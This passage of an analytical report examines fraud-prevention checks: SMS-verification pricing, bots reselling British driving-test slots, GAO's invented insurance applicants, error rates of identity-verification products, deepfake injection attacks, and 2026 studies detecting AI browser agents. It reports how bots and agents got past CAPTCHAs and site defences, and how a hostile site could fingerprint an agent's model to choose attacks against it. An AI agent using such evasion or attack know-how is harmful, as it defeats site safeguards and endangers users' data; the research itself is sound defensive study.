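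A verification typically costs less than 30 cents. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives averages for particular platforms:

| Platform | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Shopify | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

At these prices, codes for 1,000 Facebook accounts cost about $80, and codes for 1,000 WhatsApp accounts cost about $1,020. Bluewin notes that other users can see a person's number on WhatsApp and Telegram. A scammer posing as a local there may need a number from the right country, which limits the choice. Particle News' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* instead reports that the researchers attribute the difference to stricter vetting by messaging apps, though both explanations could be true.

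Prices for fake accounts also vary by country. Particle News reports prices near $5 in Japan and around $3 in Australia, where SIM cards are more expensive and more tightly regulated. This suggests that a government can make fake accounts more expensive by regulating phone companies, without asking every website to identify its users.

The index records what vendors charge for a verification code, and an account that passes the phone check may still fail a later one. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the index covers social media and commercial platforms, so it doesn't give a price for a fake account at a benefits agency. But an agency or college that texts a code to a new applicant relies on the same kind of evidence. If the vendors' phone numbers work on its system, the check would probably cost a fraudster between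 a few cents and a few dollars.

Whether that is enough depends on what the account is worth. Someone who wants 1,000 email addresses for small discounts might give up if each one cost $5, but a thief who expects a $2,000 refund won't. The same reasoning applies to application fees. Lane now requires a $25 deposit, though its staff were reluctant to put up a barrier. Kiran Kodithala, whose company sells fraud detection to colleges, told Gerut that a fraudster will readily pay $15 or $25 for a chance at thousands, and that a fee also attracts people with stolen cards. He has a product to sell, but his arithmetic holds where aid is at stake. A deposit may well deter people who only want email addresses.

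### Britain's driving-test slots

In Great Britain, practical driving tests are scarce. Learners book them on a website run by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which missed an estimated 1.1 million tests because of the pandemic and then had too few examiners to meet rising demand. In September 2025, 70% of test centres were at the maximum wait of 24 weeks, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). A weekday test costs £62, but some people reported paying a third party up to £500.

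Two kinds of business grew out of the shortage. Cancellation checkers use bots to watch for slots that other learners give up, then alert a paying customer or move the customer's booking. Resellers take slots first and then look for buyers.

Two features of the booking system made resale possible. DVSA didn't check that the person booking was the learner or instructor whose licence number they entered. It also let instructors swap tests between pupils, so that those who were most ready could go first. The system allowed only one booking per learner's licence, so resellers collected many licence numbers and held a slot under each, sometimes without the learners' knowledge. A buyer booked any available test, however far off, and the reseller swapped it for a better one. Some learners had more than 100 swaps in their names. Swapped tests rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, when they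 made up 17% of all tests.

In a public call for evidence, 31% of people who answered a question about using resellers said they had used one. Respondents were self-selected and included parents and instructors, so the share among all learners could be quite different.

The bots also put a heavy load on the website. Daily requests rose from about 10 million in September 2024 to about 50 million a year later. On the busiest day they reached 94 million, about 48 times the number of tests DVSA provided in all of 2024–25. Bot makers got past one key defence within a day. DVSA told auditors that it couldn't distinguish bookings made by bots from those made by people, and so didn't know how many learners really wanted a test.

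Many honest learners probably added to the confusion. Learners with tests booked in Inverness, in the north of Scotland, lived an average of 133 kilometres away. Some may have been students living nearby, but others had booked whatever slot was free and planned to move the test closer to home.

#### The 2026 rules

According to *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, the government's guidance for learners, learners have been able to change a driving test booking only twice since 31 March 2026, down from six times. Since 12 May, only the learner may book or manage a test, and booking one for somebody else is against the law. Since 9 June, learners can move a test only to one of the three nearest centres or back to the centre they first chose.

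At first, the rule on who may book a driving test relied on learners declaring that they were the person taking it. DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) told instructors that it was adding no identity checks "at this stage". Pandemic Unemployment Assistance also began with self-certification, but a false declaration is worth less for driving tests, because a reseller who books in one learner's name makes money only by passing the slot to another learner. According to DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026), the agency had added identity and consent checks to swaps by August. Those checks apply at the point where the reseller gets paid.

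A cancellation checker can log in with the customer's own details and book a slot in her name without a swap, and an identity check would find nothing wrong with the booking. DVSA therefore has to catch these services by how they behave. Its *New driving test booking rules* explains that its terms now forbid bots and automated searching of any kind, and its *Driving test booking* warns that activity unlike normal personal use will lead to a 12-month suspension from online booking.

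By 12 June, the DVSA had suspended 4,034 accounts and cancelled 450 tests bought with payment cards linked to many other bookings, according to *DVSA announces major crackdown on driving test booking misuse across UK* (2026) by the driving school driveJohnson's. Learners whose accounts were suspended can still book by phone, which helps anyone whose licence number a reseller used without permission.

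The results so far are mixed:

| Measure | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| Share of appointments still free to book | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| First week with at least 10% of appointments free | 22.1 weeks away | 20.7 weeks away |
| Median time between booking and test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

More slots are free, but DVSA doesn't credit the rules alone. It also had 157 more examiners than a year before and carried out a record 197,295 tests in July. The median wait got longer, which DVSA says it expected as the unofficial ways of finding an earlier test closed. The old median presumably included many learners who had used a bot or a reseller to get an early slot. DVSA's *Driving test appointments* gives a median of 10.3 weeks for tests taken in October, still above the March figure.

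The rules also make finding an earlier test tedious for an honest learner. DVSA doesn't send alerts when a slot comes free, and most centres have no waiting list. It advises learners to keep checking the website, but not so often that the system blocks them. An AI agent could do this easily, but the ban on automated searching applies even if the learner owns the agent and wants the test for herself. A human helper may assist only while the learner is present. DVSA plans to let learners who need extra support appoint someone to deal with the agency for them, but it hasn't published the details.

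### What each fraud needs

A benefits thief needs the identity of a real person who appears to qualify, and one good identity can bring in a large sum. Someone who collects accounts doesn't need real identities but needs many users who look different from each other. An appointment reseller needs to book a slot before other people do and have a way to transfer it to a buyer.

| Fraud | What it depends on | Checks that address this | What can still get through |
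|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits claims | A real, eligible person's identity | Match the applicant to the identity's owner; compare claims across states | People who lend their identity or lie about their income |
| Mass accounts | Many users who look distinct | Raise the cost of each account; limit accounts per person; look for shared details | Fraudsters with cheap numbers or paid recruits |
| Scarce appointments | Speed, and slots that can change hands | Limit searches; restrict swaps; allot slots by queue | A learner's own software searching at a human pace |

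A check designed for one of these frauds can be nearly useless against another. Limiting each person to one account wouldn't have stopped a thief who filed a single unemployment claim in each victim's name. A cap on searches wouldn't have stopped him either, because benefits were backdated and he didn't need to work quickly. A face check would have stopped many stolen-identity claims, but it does little about a cancellation checker whose customer is a real learner driver and will willingly show her licence to the camera.

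The categories overlap. The British resellers needed speed, but because DVSA allowed only one booking per licence, they also needed a stock of other people's licence numbers. A ghost student may start as one of many fake accounts and become a case of benefits fraud only when someone files a FAFSA in its name. If a college checks identity only at that step, it protects the federal money, but fake students still take up places in its classes.

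The case for blocking automation is also strongest for appointments. A learner driver whose AI agent checks for cancellations every minute gets a test slot that another eligible learner might have found by hand. If every learner had such an agent, nobody would gain much and the website would have to handle far more traffic. By contrast, a claimant who uses an agent to apply for unemployment benefits takes nothing from other eligible claimants.

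A waiting list would remove most of the advantage of speed, and so most of the reason to ban a learner's agent. An agent could add her name to the list but couldn't move her up. Resellers could still fill the list with borrowed licence numbers if learners could trade places, so the checks on swaps would have to stay. When a reader of DVSA's August update proposed a queue for each test centre, the agency replied that this would be a significant change and that the current system lets learners choose when to take their test. DVSA's *New driving test booking service* (2026) says the replacement booking system is nearly ready for a trial, but that system will not create any more tests.

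## Audits and laboratory tests of identity checks

Prosecutions and loss estimates leave out undetected fraud and include little about honest people whom a check turned away. Auditors and laboratories can count both kinds of mistake because they know in advance which applicants are genuine.

### Invented applicants for health insurance

GAO, the congressional audit agency, has repeatedly applied for subsidised health insurance in the names of people it made up. The insurance comes through the federal Marketplace, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs at HealthCare.gov. The subsidy, a tax credit that the government can pay directly to the insurer each month, cost nearly $124 billion for about 19.5 million people in 2024, according to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025).

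| | Late 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented applicants | 4 | 20, including the 4 from 2024 |
| Approved | 4 | 19 |
| Still covered | 4 through December | 18 in September |
| Subsidy paid | About $2,350 a month | Over $10,000 a month |

Only one applicant was never approved in 2025, because the broker stopped responding and GAO gave up on the application. The Marketplace later cancelled one enrolment because GAO hadn't sent the requested proof of citizenship.

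GAO has published the details of the four 2024 cases, all of which used Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. Two of the invented applicants applied on HealthCare.gov, which asks questions based on the applicant's credit report. Both failed because they had no credit reports, but the Marketplace cleared them after GAO sent counterfeit identity documents. Checking the documents against the supposed issuers' records would presumably have exposed the forgeries.

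The other two applied by phone through insurance brokers, and nobody asked them for an identity document. The brokers' software flagged the Social Security numbers as unverified, but each broker then called the Marketplace's call centre, and the application went through with the invalid number.

The eligibility checks did no better. The Marketplace did not ask one applicant for any proof of income or citizenship. It asked others for proof, but set deadlines after the end of the year, when the coverage they had applied for was already over. It notified one applicant that it had confirmed her income from her documents, although GAO had sent none.

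Brokers are the closest thing the Marketplace already has to AI agents, since they fill in and submit applications for other people. They must have the applicant's recorded consent, and the systems they use must provide for identity proofing. But in GAO's two cases, applying through an intermediary involved less identity checking than applying directly. Brokers also have a motive to cheat, because insurers pay them for enrolments. GAO found that at least 160,000 applications in 2024 had changes the customer had probably not authorised. In July 2026 GAO reported that CMS was considering new controls on brokers for 2027 but hadn't decided on any.

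GAO also searched the Marketplace's records for signs of misused identities. One Social Security number appeared on more than 125 insurance policies in 2023, with a combined 71 years of coverage. More than 19,000 others matched a dead person's number but not the name or date of birth, which could point to synthetic identities. CMS allows a new enrolment under a number already in use so that a victim of identity theft can still get insurance. This spares the victim the trouble that Murat Mayor had with student aid, but CMS then has to find the duplicates afterwards.

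Twenty applications can show that a weakness exists, but not how many people exploit it or how often the Marketplace rejects genuine applicants. GAO warns against generalising from them. Because the investigators submitted so few, they also didn't test whether CMS would notice a ring that filed hundreds of similar applications.

### Why knowledge questions fail after a data leak

The credit-report questions stopped GAO's invented applicants only because the applicants had no credit history to ask about. A thief using a real person's identity would have been asked about that person's history, and might well have known the answers from a data breach. Unlike a password, past addresses and loans can't be changed after a breach.

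Making the test harder doesn't help. Suppose a woman remembers each answer nine times out of ten, and the system requires four correct answers. She passes about 66% of the time, while a thief who reads the answers from her stolen file passes every time. Adding a fifth question lowers her chances to 59% and leaves his unchanged.

### The two errors and the threshold between them

Other checks do become harder for thieves to pass when an agency tightens them, but they also become harder for honest applicants. The false-acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent attempts that a check passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logins and identity checks, defines both rates for documents. It separately counts attempts in which the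 software never gets a usable picture, so a product can have a low false-rejection rate and still fail many honest people.

Most checks produce a score, and the agency chooses the lowest score it will accept. Take the invented agency from earlier, with 9,000 honest applicants and 1,000 fraudulent ones, and suppose its software scores each document from 0 to 100 for how genuine it looks:

| Lowest accepted score | Honest applicants rejected | Frauds accepted |
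|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 (1%) | 200 (20%) |
| 60 | 450 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| 80 | 1,350 (15%) | 10 (1%) |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 stops 40 more frauds and rejects 900 more honest people. If each fraud would have cost $2,000, about the size of a ghost student's refund, the agency saves $80,000, or $89 for each additional honest person it rejects. If each would have cost $29,000, the average for the suspect multistate unemployment claims, it saves nearly $1.2 million. A threshold that makes sense for one program may therefore be wrong for another. Only a better product or an additional source of evidence can reduce both errors.

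At a threshold of 80, the agency rejects 2,340 people, and 58% of them are honest. If it counted every rejection as a fraud prevented, it would report more than twice as many frauds as it had stopped. Arun Vemury, who directs the biometric and identity technology centre at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), warned of this mistake in Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025). He said people tend to assume the technology is right, and it is hard to tell an attempted fraud from someone who gave up. Even the companies that sell these products often depend on their customers to tell them how many frauds get through and how many real people fail to.

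### Honest people on their own phones

The largest public test of whole products comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the federal government. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,991 volunteers whom GSA recruited across the United States and its territories between August 2023 and April 2024.

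Each volunteer used a mobile device to photograph an identity card and take a selfie with each of five commercial products, in random order. They worked in their own surroundings and didn't learn whether they had passed. The researchers reviewed every attempt by hand to keep frauds out of the results. They also mixed in known frauds so that a vendor couldn't improve its score by approving everyone, but they didn't publish how many of these frauds each product caught.

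In this study, a false rejection meant that a product refused a genuine person for any reason, such as a blurred picture, a doubtful document, a poor face match or a failed liveness check (a test that the face belongs to someone present at the time). The products appear under code names.

| Product | False-rejection rate | Range within which groups counted as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
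| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0%–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4%–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7%–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander volunteers (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3%–21.3% | Black volunteers and those with the darkest skin tones (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9%–61.3% | None |

To set the ranges, the researchers recalculated the results for 1,000 random resamples of the volunteers. They used the largest shift in any group's rejection rate in each resample to estimate how far a group might differ from the average by chance. For each product, they used a single margin across age, gender, race or ethnicity, and skin tone, because testing many groups one by one would produce some false alarms.

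"Equitable" in this study means that the researchers couldn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there was none. Badger could have rejected 22% of one group, against an average of 14.3%, and still have counted as equitable. The margin is wider for small groups, and only 576 volunteers were in the group with the darkest skin tones. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all came close to their upper limits for that group, so Dingo may not be the only system with the problem. Equal treatment isn't enough either, since Hedgehog rejected more than half of all volunteers.

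The true rates could well be higher. The results leave out volunteers who quit before finishing all five products, and Fatima and colleagues think those people may have been less comfortable with the technology. People with no identity card or camera couldn't take part. Field studies of live programs, discussed later, are better evidence about this group.

The published figures don't show which step caused the rejections. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) describes the results as preliminary and mentions a planned report on errors at each step. GSA also intended to examine whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer false rejections. If so, poor applicants may fail more often for a reason unrelated to their faces or documents.

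### Homeland Security's tests of documents, faces and liveness

DHS tests each step separately, at a facility in Maryland. It began with a technology demonstration and followed it with the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which ran through 2025 and into January 2026. The rally set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure. Some results from the rally show how widely the products differ:

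| Product tested | Genuine attempts rejected | Fraudulent attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Document check with the best overall result | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Document check with the fewest false rejections | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Document check with the most false rejections | Over 97% | Over 10% |
| A face matcher that met every goal | Under 0.68% | Under 0.01% |
| Best liveness check that needs no action from the user | Under 0.5% | 1.7% |
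| Liveness check, with user action, that stopped every attack | About 6% | 0% |

#### Documents

The document checks did worst. Of seven systems, two met the minimum standard for false acceptances, three met the minimum for false rejections, and only one met both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Microblink, which sells identity software, says that system is its own, and the system's error rates come from Microblink.

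The worst system accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents but more than 10% of fakes. Vemury had offered one explanation after the earlier demonstration, which was that the security features on a physical licence aren't necessarily designed for online checks.

The two best-known results show a trade-off between refusing honest applicants and accepting fraudsters. If the invented agency used the system with the fewest false rejections, it would wrongly refuse 54 of its 9,000 honest applicants and accept 138 of its 1,000 fraudsters, assuming that every fraudster sent a fake document like those in the test. With Microblink's system, it would refuse about 284 honest applicants and accept about nine fraudsters.

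These rates may not hold for every state's documents. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that results in the earlier demonstration, which used 1,000 real cards and 1,000 fakes, varied with the issuing state and the phone. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST included this in its identity guidelines. At 10%, the invented agency would still turn away 900 honest people at this step alone. Accounts of the rally's sample differ. Biometric Update mentions cards from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states.

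#### Faces

Face matching is the most reliable step, at least with a good product. The DHS Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) tested 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals, but three failed to match more than half of the pairs of photos that showed the same person, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

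Errors often occur before the software compares any faces. In the earlier demonstration, 55% of errors occurred when the software tried to extract the photograph from the document. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* adds that rotated pictures were a common problem.

False-acceptance rates for faces usually come from comparing random strangers, which makes the rates misleadingly low because most strangers differ in age, sex or ethnicity. When the rally compared demographically similar people, the median system made 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 systems kept them to an acceptable level. One of the better systems, from the vendor Shufti, made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000.

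A face match adds little if the document is false, so a good face matcher can't make up for a bad document check.

#### Liveness

Liveness checks are either active, which require the user to do something, or passive, which analyse an ordinary selfie. The rally tested six active and 12 passive systems on 645 volunteers, according to Paravision, whose product did best among the passive ones.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for accepting genuine users, but only Paravision's met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. Three of the six active systems met the standard for stopping attacks, but only two met the standard for accepting genuine users. One active system, Idemia's, met both. It rejected 4.8% of genuine users, accepted 3.3% of attacks and took 23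 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for Paravision's.

Active checks can also be harder for older people. In the earlier 660-person demonstration, active checks rejected 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. The median passive system rejected none of its genuine users. An agency that chose an active system for its security could shut out more older applicants, though Paravision's result suggests it may no longer have to make that trade-off.

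#### All three steps together

A genuine applicant has to pass every step, so small errors add up. If an agency combined Microblink's document check with Shufti's face matcher and Idemia's liveness check, about 8% of genuine applicants would fail at least one step, assuming the errors were independent. With Paravision's liveness check instead of Idemia's, about 4% would.

Vemury's team found that of more than 3,000 combinations of products from the earlier demonstration, only 5% let real people complete the process at least 90% of the time. The best product in the GSA study, which rejected 10.5% of real people, would have just missed that mark. That may still be a good result, because the GSA volunteers used their own phones in whatever light they had, while DHS tested a few phone models at one site.

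*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) tested several commercial liveness checks on paid volunteers in three capture scenarios to examine how lighting and other conditions affect the checks' performance.

### AI-generated faces and fraudsters who adapt

An AI-generated face can reach an identity check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera something other than a live face, such as a picture on a screen. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video directly to the software. The DHS liveness tests tested systems against presentation attacks. A system that stopped all of them could still accept an injected deepfake, so the 0% in the table doesn't measure its resistance to AI-generated video.

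A European standard for identity proofing now requires independent tests against injection attacks, in which video from another source replaces the camera's, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). That paper examines whether a phone's motion sensors could help detect such attacks. A person taking a selfie moves the phone slightly, and the sensors record this without the user having to do anything extra. If the video comes from another source, the motion data may be missing, show unusually little movement or not match the video.

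The researchers built a public dataset from a commercial selfie app, with simulated attacks that included stationary phones and sensor records shifted in time. They caution that this isn't a complete injection test. It also includes no attacker who knows the software checks for movement and tries to imitate it.

The DHS results have the same weakness. The DHS laboratory chose a set of fakes and ran them through each product, whereas a fraud ring can drop whatever fails and repeat whatever works. Even a ring that learns nothing has about a 59% chance of getting at least one of 100 fakes past a document check that accepts 0.88% of them, assuming that each attempt is independent. An agency can lower those odds by comparing applications with one another and blocking the ring after its first few failures, but none of these laboratory tests measured that defence.

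## Experiments on telling AI agents from people on websites

A college or benefits agency would have to recognise automated applications before it could stop them. Researchers can test how well agents can be recognised by sending known agents and known people to a website they control and comparing the traces they leave. Three teams did this in 2026, and all three could tell the agents from the people in their tests. It is less certain that a college or agency could do the same with its own applicants, or that doing so would catch much fraud.

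### What a site can read about a visitor

A site knows each visitor's network address because it needs the address to send the page. It can look up whether the address belongs to a home internet provider, a university or a data centre, and few people browse from a data centre.

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The list varies with the software, so it serves as a connection fingerprint. Once the page loads, a script can read the screen size, installed fonts, browser version and number of processor cores. Together these details form a browser fingerprint, which can single out one computer among many.

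The script can also record behaviour, such as the gaps between keystrokes, the path of the pointer and how the page scrolls. Elmore and Wolters write in *Introducing Precursor* that their employer, Cloudflare, considers this behaviour hard to fake because a person's wrist moves a mouse in an arc, the hand trembles slightly, and there is a delay between seeing a box and clicking it.

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") sets the visitor a task, such as reading distorted text or picking out images. The task is meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how these tasks stopped being hard for computers as software became able to read the text and recognise the images. Newer products, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, mostly score the visitor's browser and behaviour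 instead.

A public program that relies on a CAPTCHA also assumes that it wants to let in anyone who is human.

### Nine protected sites and six agents

For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues built ten versions of a simple website and put defences on nine. They recorded 1,449 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026. Six AI agents made 1,079 of these, older kinds of automated program made 330, and people made 40. An agent succeeded if it submitted a form with three fields.

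The researchers ran most of the agents with more than one model or setting, which gave 16 combinations:

| Defence | Combinations stopped, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| A file asking bots to stay away | 0 |
| A filter on the name a program gives for itself | 0 |
| A calculation the visitor's computer must complete | 0 |
| Turnstile | 2 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 3 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 6 |
| The Prosopo CAPTCHA | 12 |
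| The file, the filter and both Cloudflare products | 6 |
| The file, the filter, the calculation and Prosopo | 12 |

OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome passed all nine defended sites. Both run on the user's own computer, as an honest applicant's agent might.

Some programs failed because they followed rules. Claude for Chrome refused 20 times to attempt the Prosopo CAPTCHA, and the researchers counted each refusal as a block. Of the older programs, only Scrapy obeyed the file that site owners use to ask bots to stay away. A student using a large company's agent may well have one with rules like these, while a fraud ring can choose an agent without them. Such a defence could therefore stop more legitimate agents than fraudulent ones.

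Agents left traces even when a defence let them through. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether a person or a tool had made each visit, and if a tool, which one. They left out the simplest programs, which don't run a full browser.

| Evidence used | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Connection fingerprint | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% |
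| All three | 99% |

Agents that run on a company's servers were the easiest to recognise because their machines have distinctive settings. An agent on the user's own computer shares the user's network address and often their connection fingerprint, so the classifier identified it mainly by browser details.

Some agents offer a stealth setting meant to hide that they are automated. These settings often made detection easier, because the altered details were no longer consistent with each other. Five of the nine sites stopped the agent Browser Use in stealth mode, while two or three stopped its ordinary cloud version.

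### Typing, scrolling and the pointer

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, also recorded behaviour. They built a site with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 undergraduates made 546 visits on their own devices.

The researchers trained classifiers to label each visit as human or as one of the seven agents, and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and wrong labels. The classifiers scored 0.82 using only browser details, 0.999 using only behaviour, and 1 using both. The score for browser details was lower because three of the agents sometimes had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same computer.

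The agents behaved very differently from the students. Their pointers appeared where they clicked without moving across the page. They scrolled in jumps, and several filled a text field in one step. Three typed key by key, with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds, while the students typed far more slowly and less evenly.

The classifier reached its best score after about three minutes of a visit when it used behaviour alone, and after about one minute when it also used browser details. The FAFSA takes longer than three minutes to complete, so a detector would have time to classify the visit before the student submitted the form.

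These scores come from tasks the classifier had already seen. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. It was lowest for flight booking, which involves a multi-step form and is the task most like a benefits application. The classifier probably made some of its errors by mistaking one agent for another, which wouldn't matter to an agency that only wanted to tell agents from people.

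Adding browser details brought the scores back to between 0.93 and 0.97. Those scores may be a poor guide to how a detector would treat new applicants, because the students used their own devices and the researchers ran the agents on other machines. The classifier could partly learn which computers belonged to whom. Wang and colleagues caution that people and agents might well share fingerprints outside the experiment.

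#### Cloudflare's result

Wang and colleagues repeated the tasks with the seven agents after turning on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished. Manus appears in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself.

The test covered only the free controls. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced the rollout of Precursor, a behavioural product, on 13 July, after both experiments. Precursor follows pointer movement and typing rhythm through a whole visit, without recording which keys the visitor presses. Elmore and Wolters say it makes detection more precise but give no error rates, so it is impossible to tell how well it would have detected the seven agents or how many people it flags by mistake.

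#### Which model is driving the agent

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of 14 language models was controlling an agent, using only the order, position and timing of its actions on Wikipedia and Amazon. F1 scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, depending on the model and the task. A classifier trained on one harness (the software that connects a model to a browser) did little better than chance on another, but training on both recovered much of the accuracy.

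The study included no human visitors, so it doesn't show whether a site could tell these agents from people. Knowing which model an agent runs on could help a criminal more than an aid office. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a hostile site could identify the model and then choose an attack known to work on it. A fake student aid site could do this to an agent holding a student's Social Security number and tax details.

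### The people these studies tested

Fayolle and colleagues made the 40 human visits themselves, using Chrome or Firefox on two Linux laptops with the same type of processor. The locally run agents used the same laptops, so that part of the comparison is fair. But a classifier trained on human visits from only two laptops could easily mistake an unfamiliar computer for a machine in a data centre. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not hold for other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

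Their laptops also connected through university networks, which websites tend to trust. An applicant on a shared connection might look more suspicious before she has typed anything.

The 56 students in the FP-Agent study are a better sample, but still a small one for estimating how often a detector would flag an honest person. If a detector flagged none of 56 randomly chosen people, its true error rate could still be about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would flag about 450 of the 9,000 honest applicants at the invented agency. The students were also undergraduates at one university, not a random sample of people who apply for unemployment insurance or food assistance.

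None of the three experiments with human visitors reports testing people who used screen readers, shared computers or old phones. This matters because some of the strongest signs of an agent are also ordinary habits of honest users:

| What a detector may treat as a sign of an agent | An honest applicant who may do the same |
|---|---|
| The pointer never travels across the page | A blind person who moves between fields with a keyboard and screen reader, or anyone using a touchscreen |
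| Text appears in a field all at once | Someone who dictates, pastes from a document or uses a password manager |
| The browser has unusual or outdated details | Someone with an old phone |
| Many visits come from the same address or device | People who share a library computer |

A vendor could train a detector on all these groups, and a good detector might learn to recognise them. Until somebody publishes a test of a detector on these groups, an agency can't know how many disabled or poor applicants it would turn away. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) mentions screen-reader users among the people whose browsing no longer fits old ideas of human behaviour. It also warns that requiring a device to prove it is genuine would exclude people with older devices.

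Real visits may also be harder to label than those in the experiments, where either a person or a program completed each task. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe single sessions that pass from a person to an agent and back. A student might log in and read the instructions, let an agent enter her details, and then check and submit the form. A detector that gives the whole visit one label will mislabel part of it.

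#### Newer agents

The agents in the Fayolle study ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. Several tools changed noticeably even during the study. The FP-Agent classifier also has no label for unfamiliar agents, so it would have to label a new product as either one of the seven agents it covers or a person.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how well a classifier could recognize that a model was new to it. The classifier scored above 0.6 for most models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but as low as 0.38 for one. An agency would therefore have to keep collecting examples of new agents and retraining its classifier, or buy the service from a company that does.

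There is some evidence that newer agents remain recognisable. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, October 2026) compared agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and related models with conventional bots and 12 people on three shopping tasks. On average, four classifiers labelled 95.8% of test visits correctly, and the best labelled all 600 correctly. None of the four mistook a person for a program.

People made only 24 of the 600 test visits, and all 24 came from four participants. Even if a detector classified all four correctly, its error rate for people could still be about 50%. The study suggests that the newer agents still behave differently from people, but it can't show that a detector would be safe to use on the public.

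### Why a perfect agent detector would not find fraud

Even if an agency had a detector that flagged every application an agent submitted and no others, a flag would be evidence of fraud only if fraudsters used agents more often than honest applicants did. The flag would multiply the odds of fraud by the share of fraudulent applications that agents submit, divided by the share of honest applications that agents submit.

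The invented agency has 9,000 honest applications and 1,000 fraudulent ones, so without any other evidence an application has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The table shows what a perfect detector would find as people's habits change:

| Honest applicants using agents | Frauds submitted by agents | Applications flagged | Share of flagged applications that are fraudulent | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
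| 1% | 90% | 990 | 91% | 100 |
| 20% | 90% | 2,700 | 33% | 100 |
| 50% | 90% | 5,400 | 17% | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| 50% | 20% | 4,700 | 4% | 800 |

In the first row, blocking agents looks like an excellent fraud policy. In the third row, five out of six people it blocks are honest, although the detector is just as accurate and the fraudsters behave the same way. In the fourth row, the flag carries no information about fraud. In the last row, an application typed by hand is more suspicious than one from an agent, because 15% of unflagged applications are fraudulent.

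Nobody has published reliable figures for how many honest applicants use agents or how many fraudulent applications agents submit, so an agency can't tell which row applies to it. The first row may be roughly accurate for some programs today. But an agency that measured its detector's success this year could find next year that the detector was mostly blocking honest people, even with no fault in the software.

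Known frauds also include many that a perfect detector of AI agents would have missed. The North Carolina straw-student scheme mostly predates capable AI agents, and two of GAO's invented insurance applicants applied by telephone, so there was no applicant's browser to examine. Someone who types a stolen name and Social Security number into a form moves the mouse, pauses and makes mistakes like anyone else, so a detector that is better at recognising people is more likely to pass them.

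Cloudflare, which sells bot detection, writes that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", and that site owners should care about what a visitor intends and does. In March, Cloudflare (2026) announced a separate product to counter account fraud by both bots and people.

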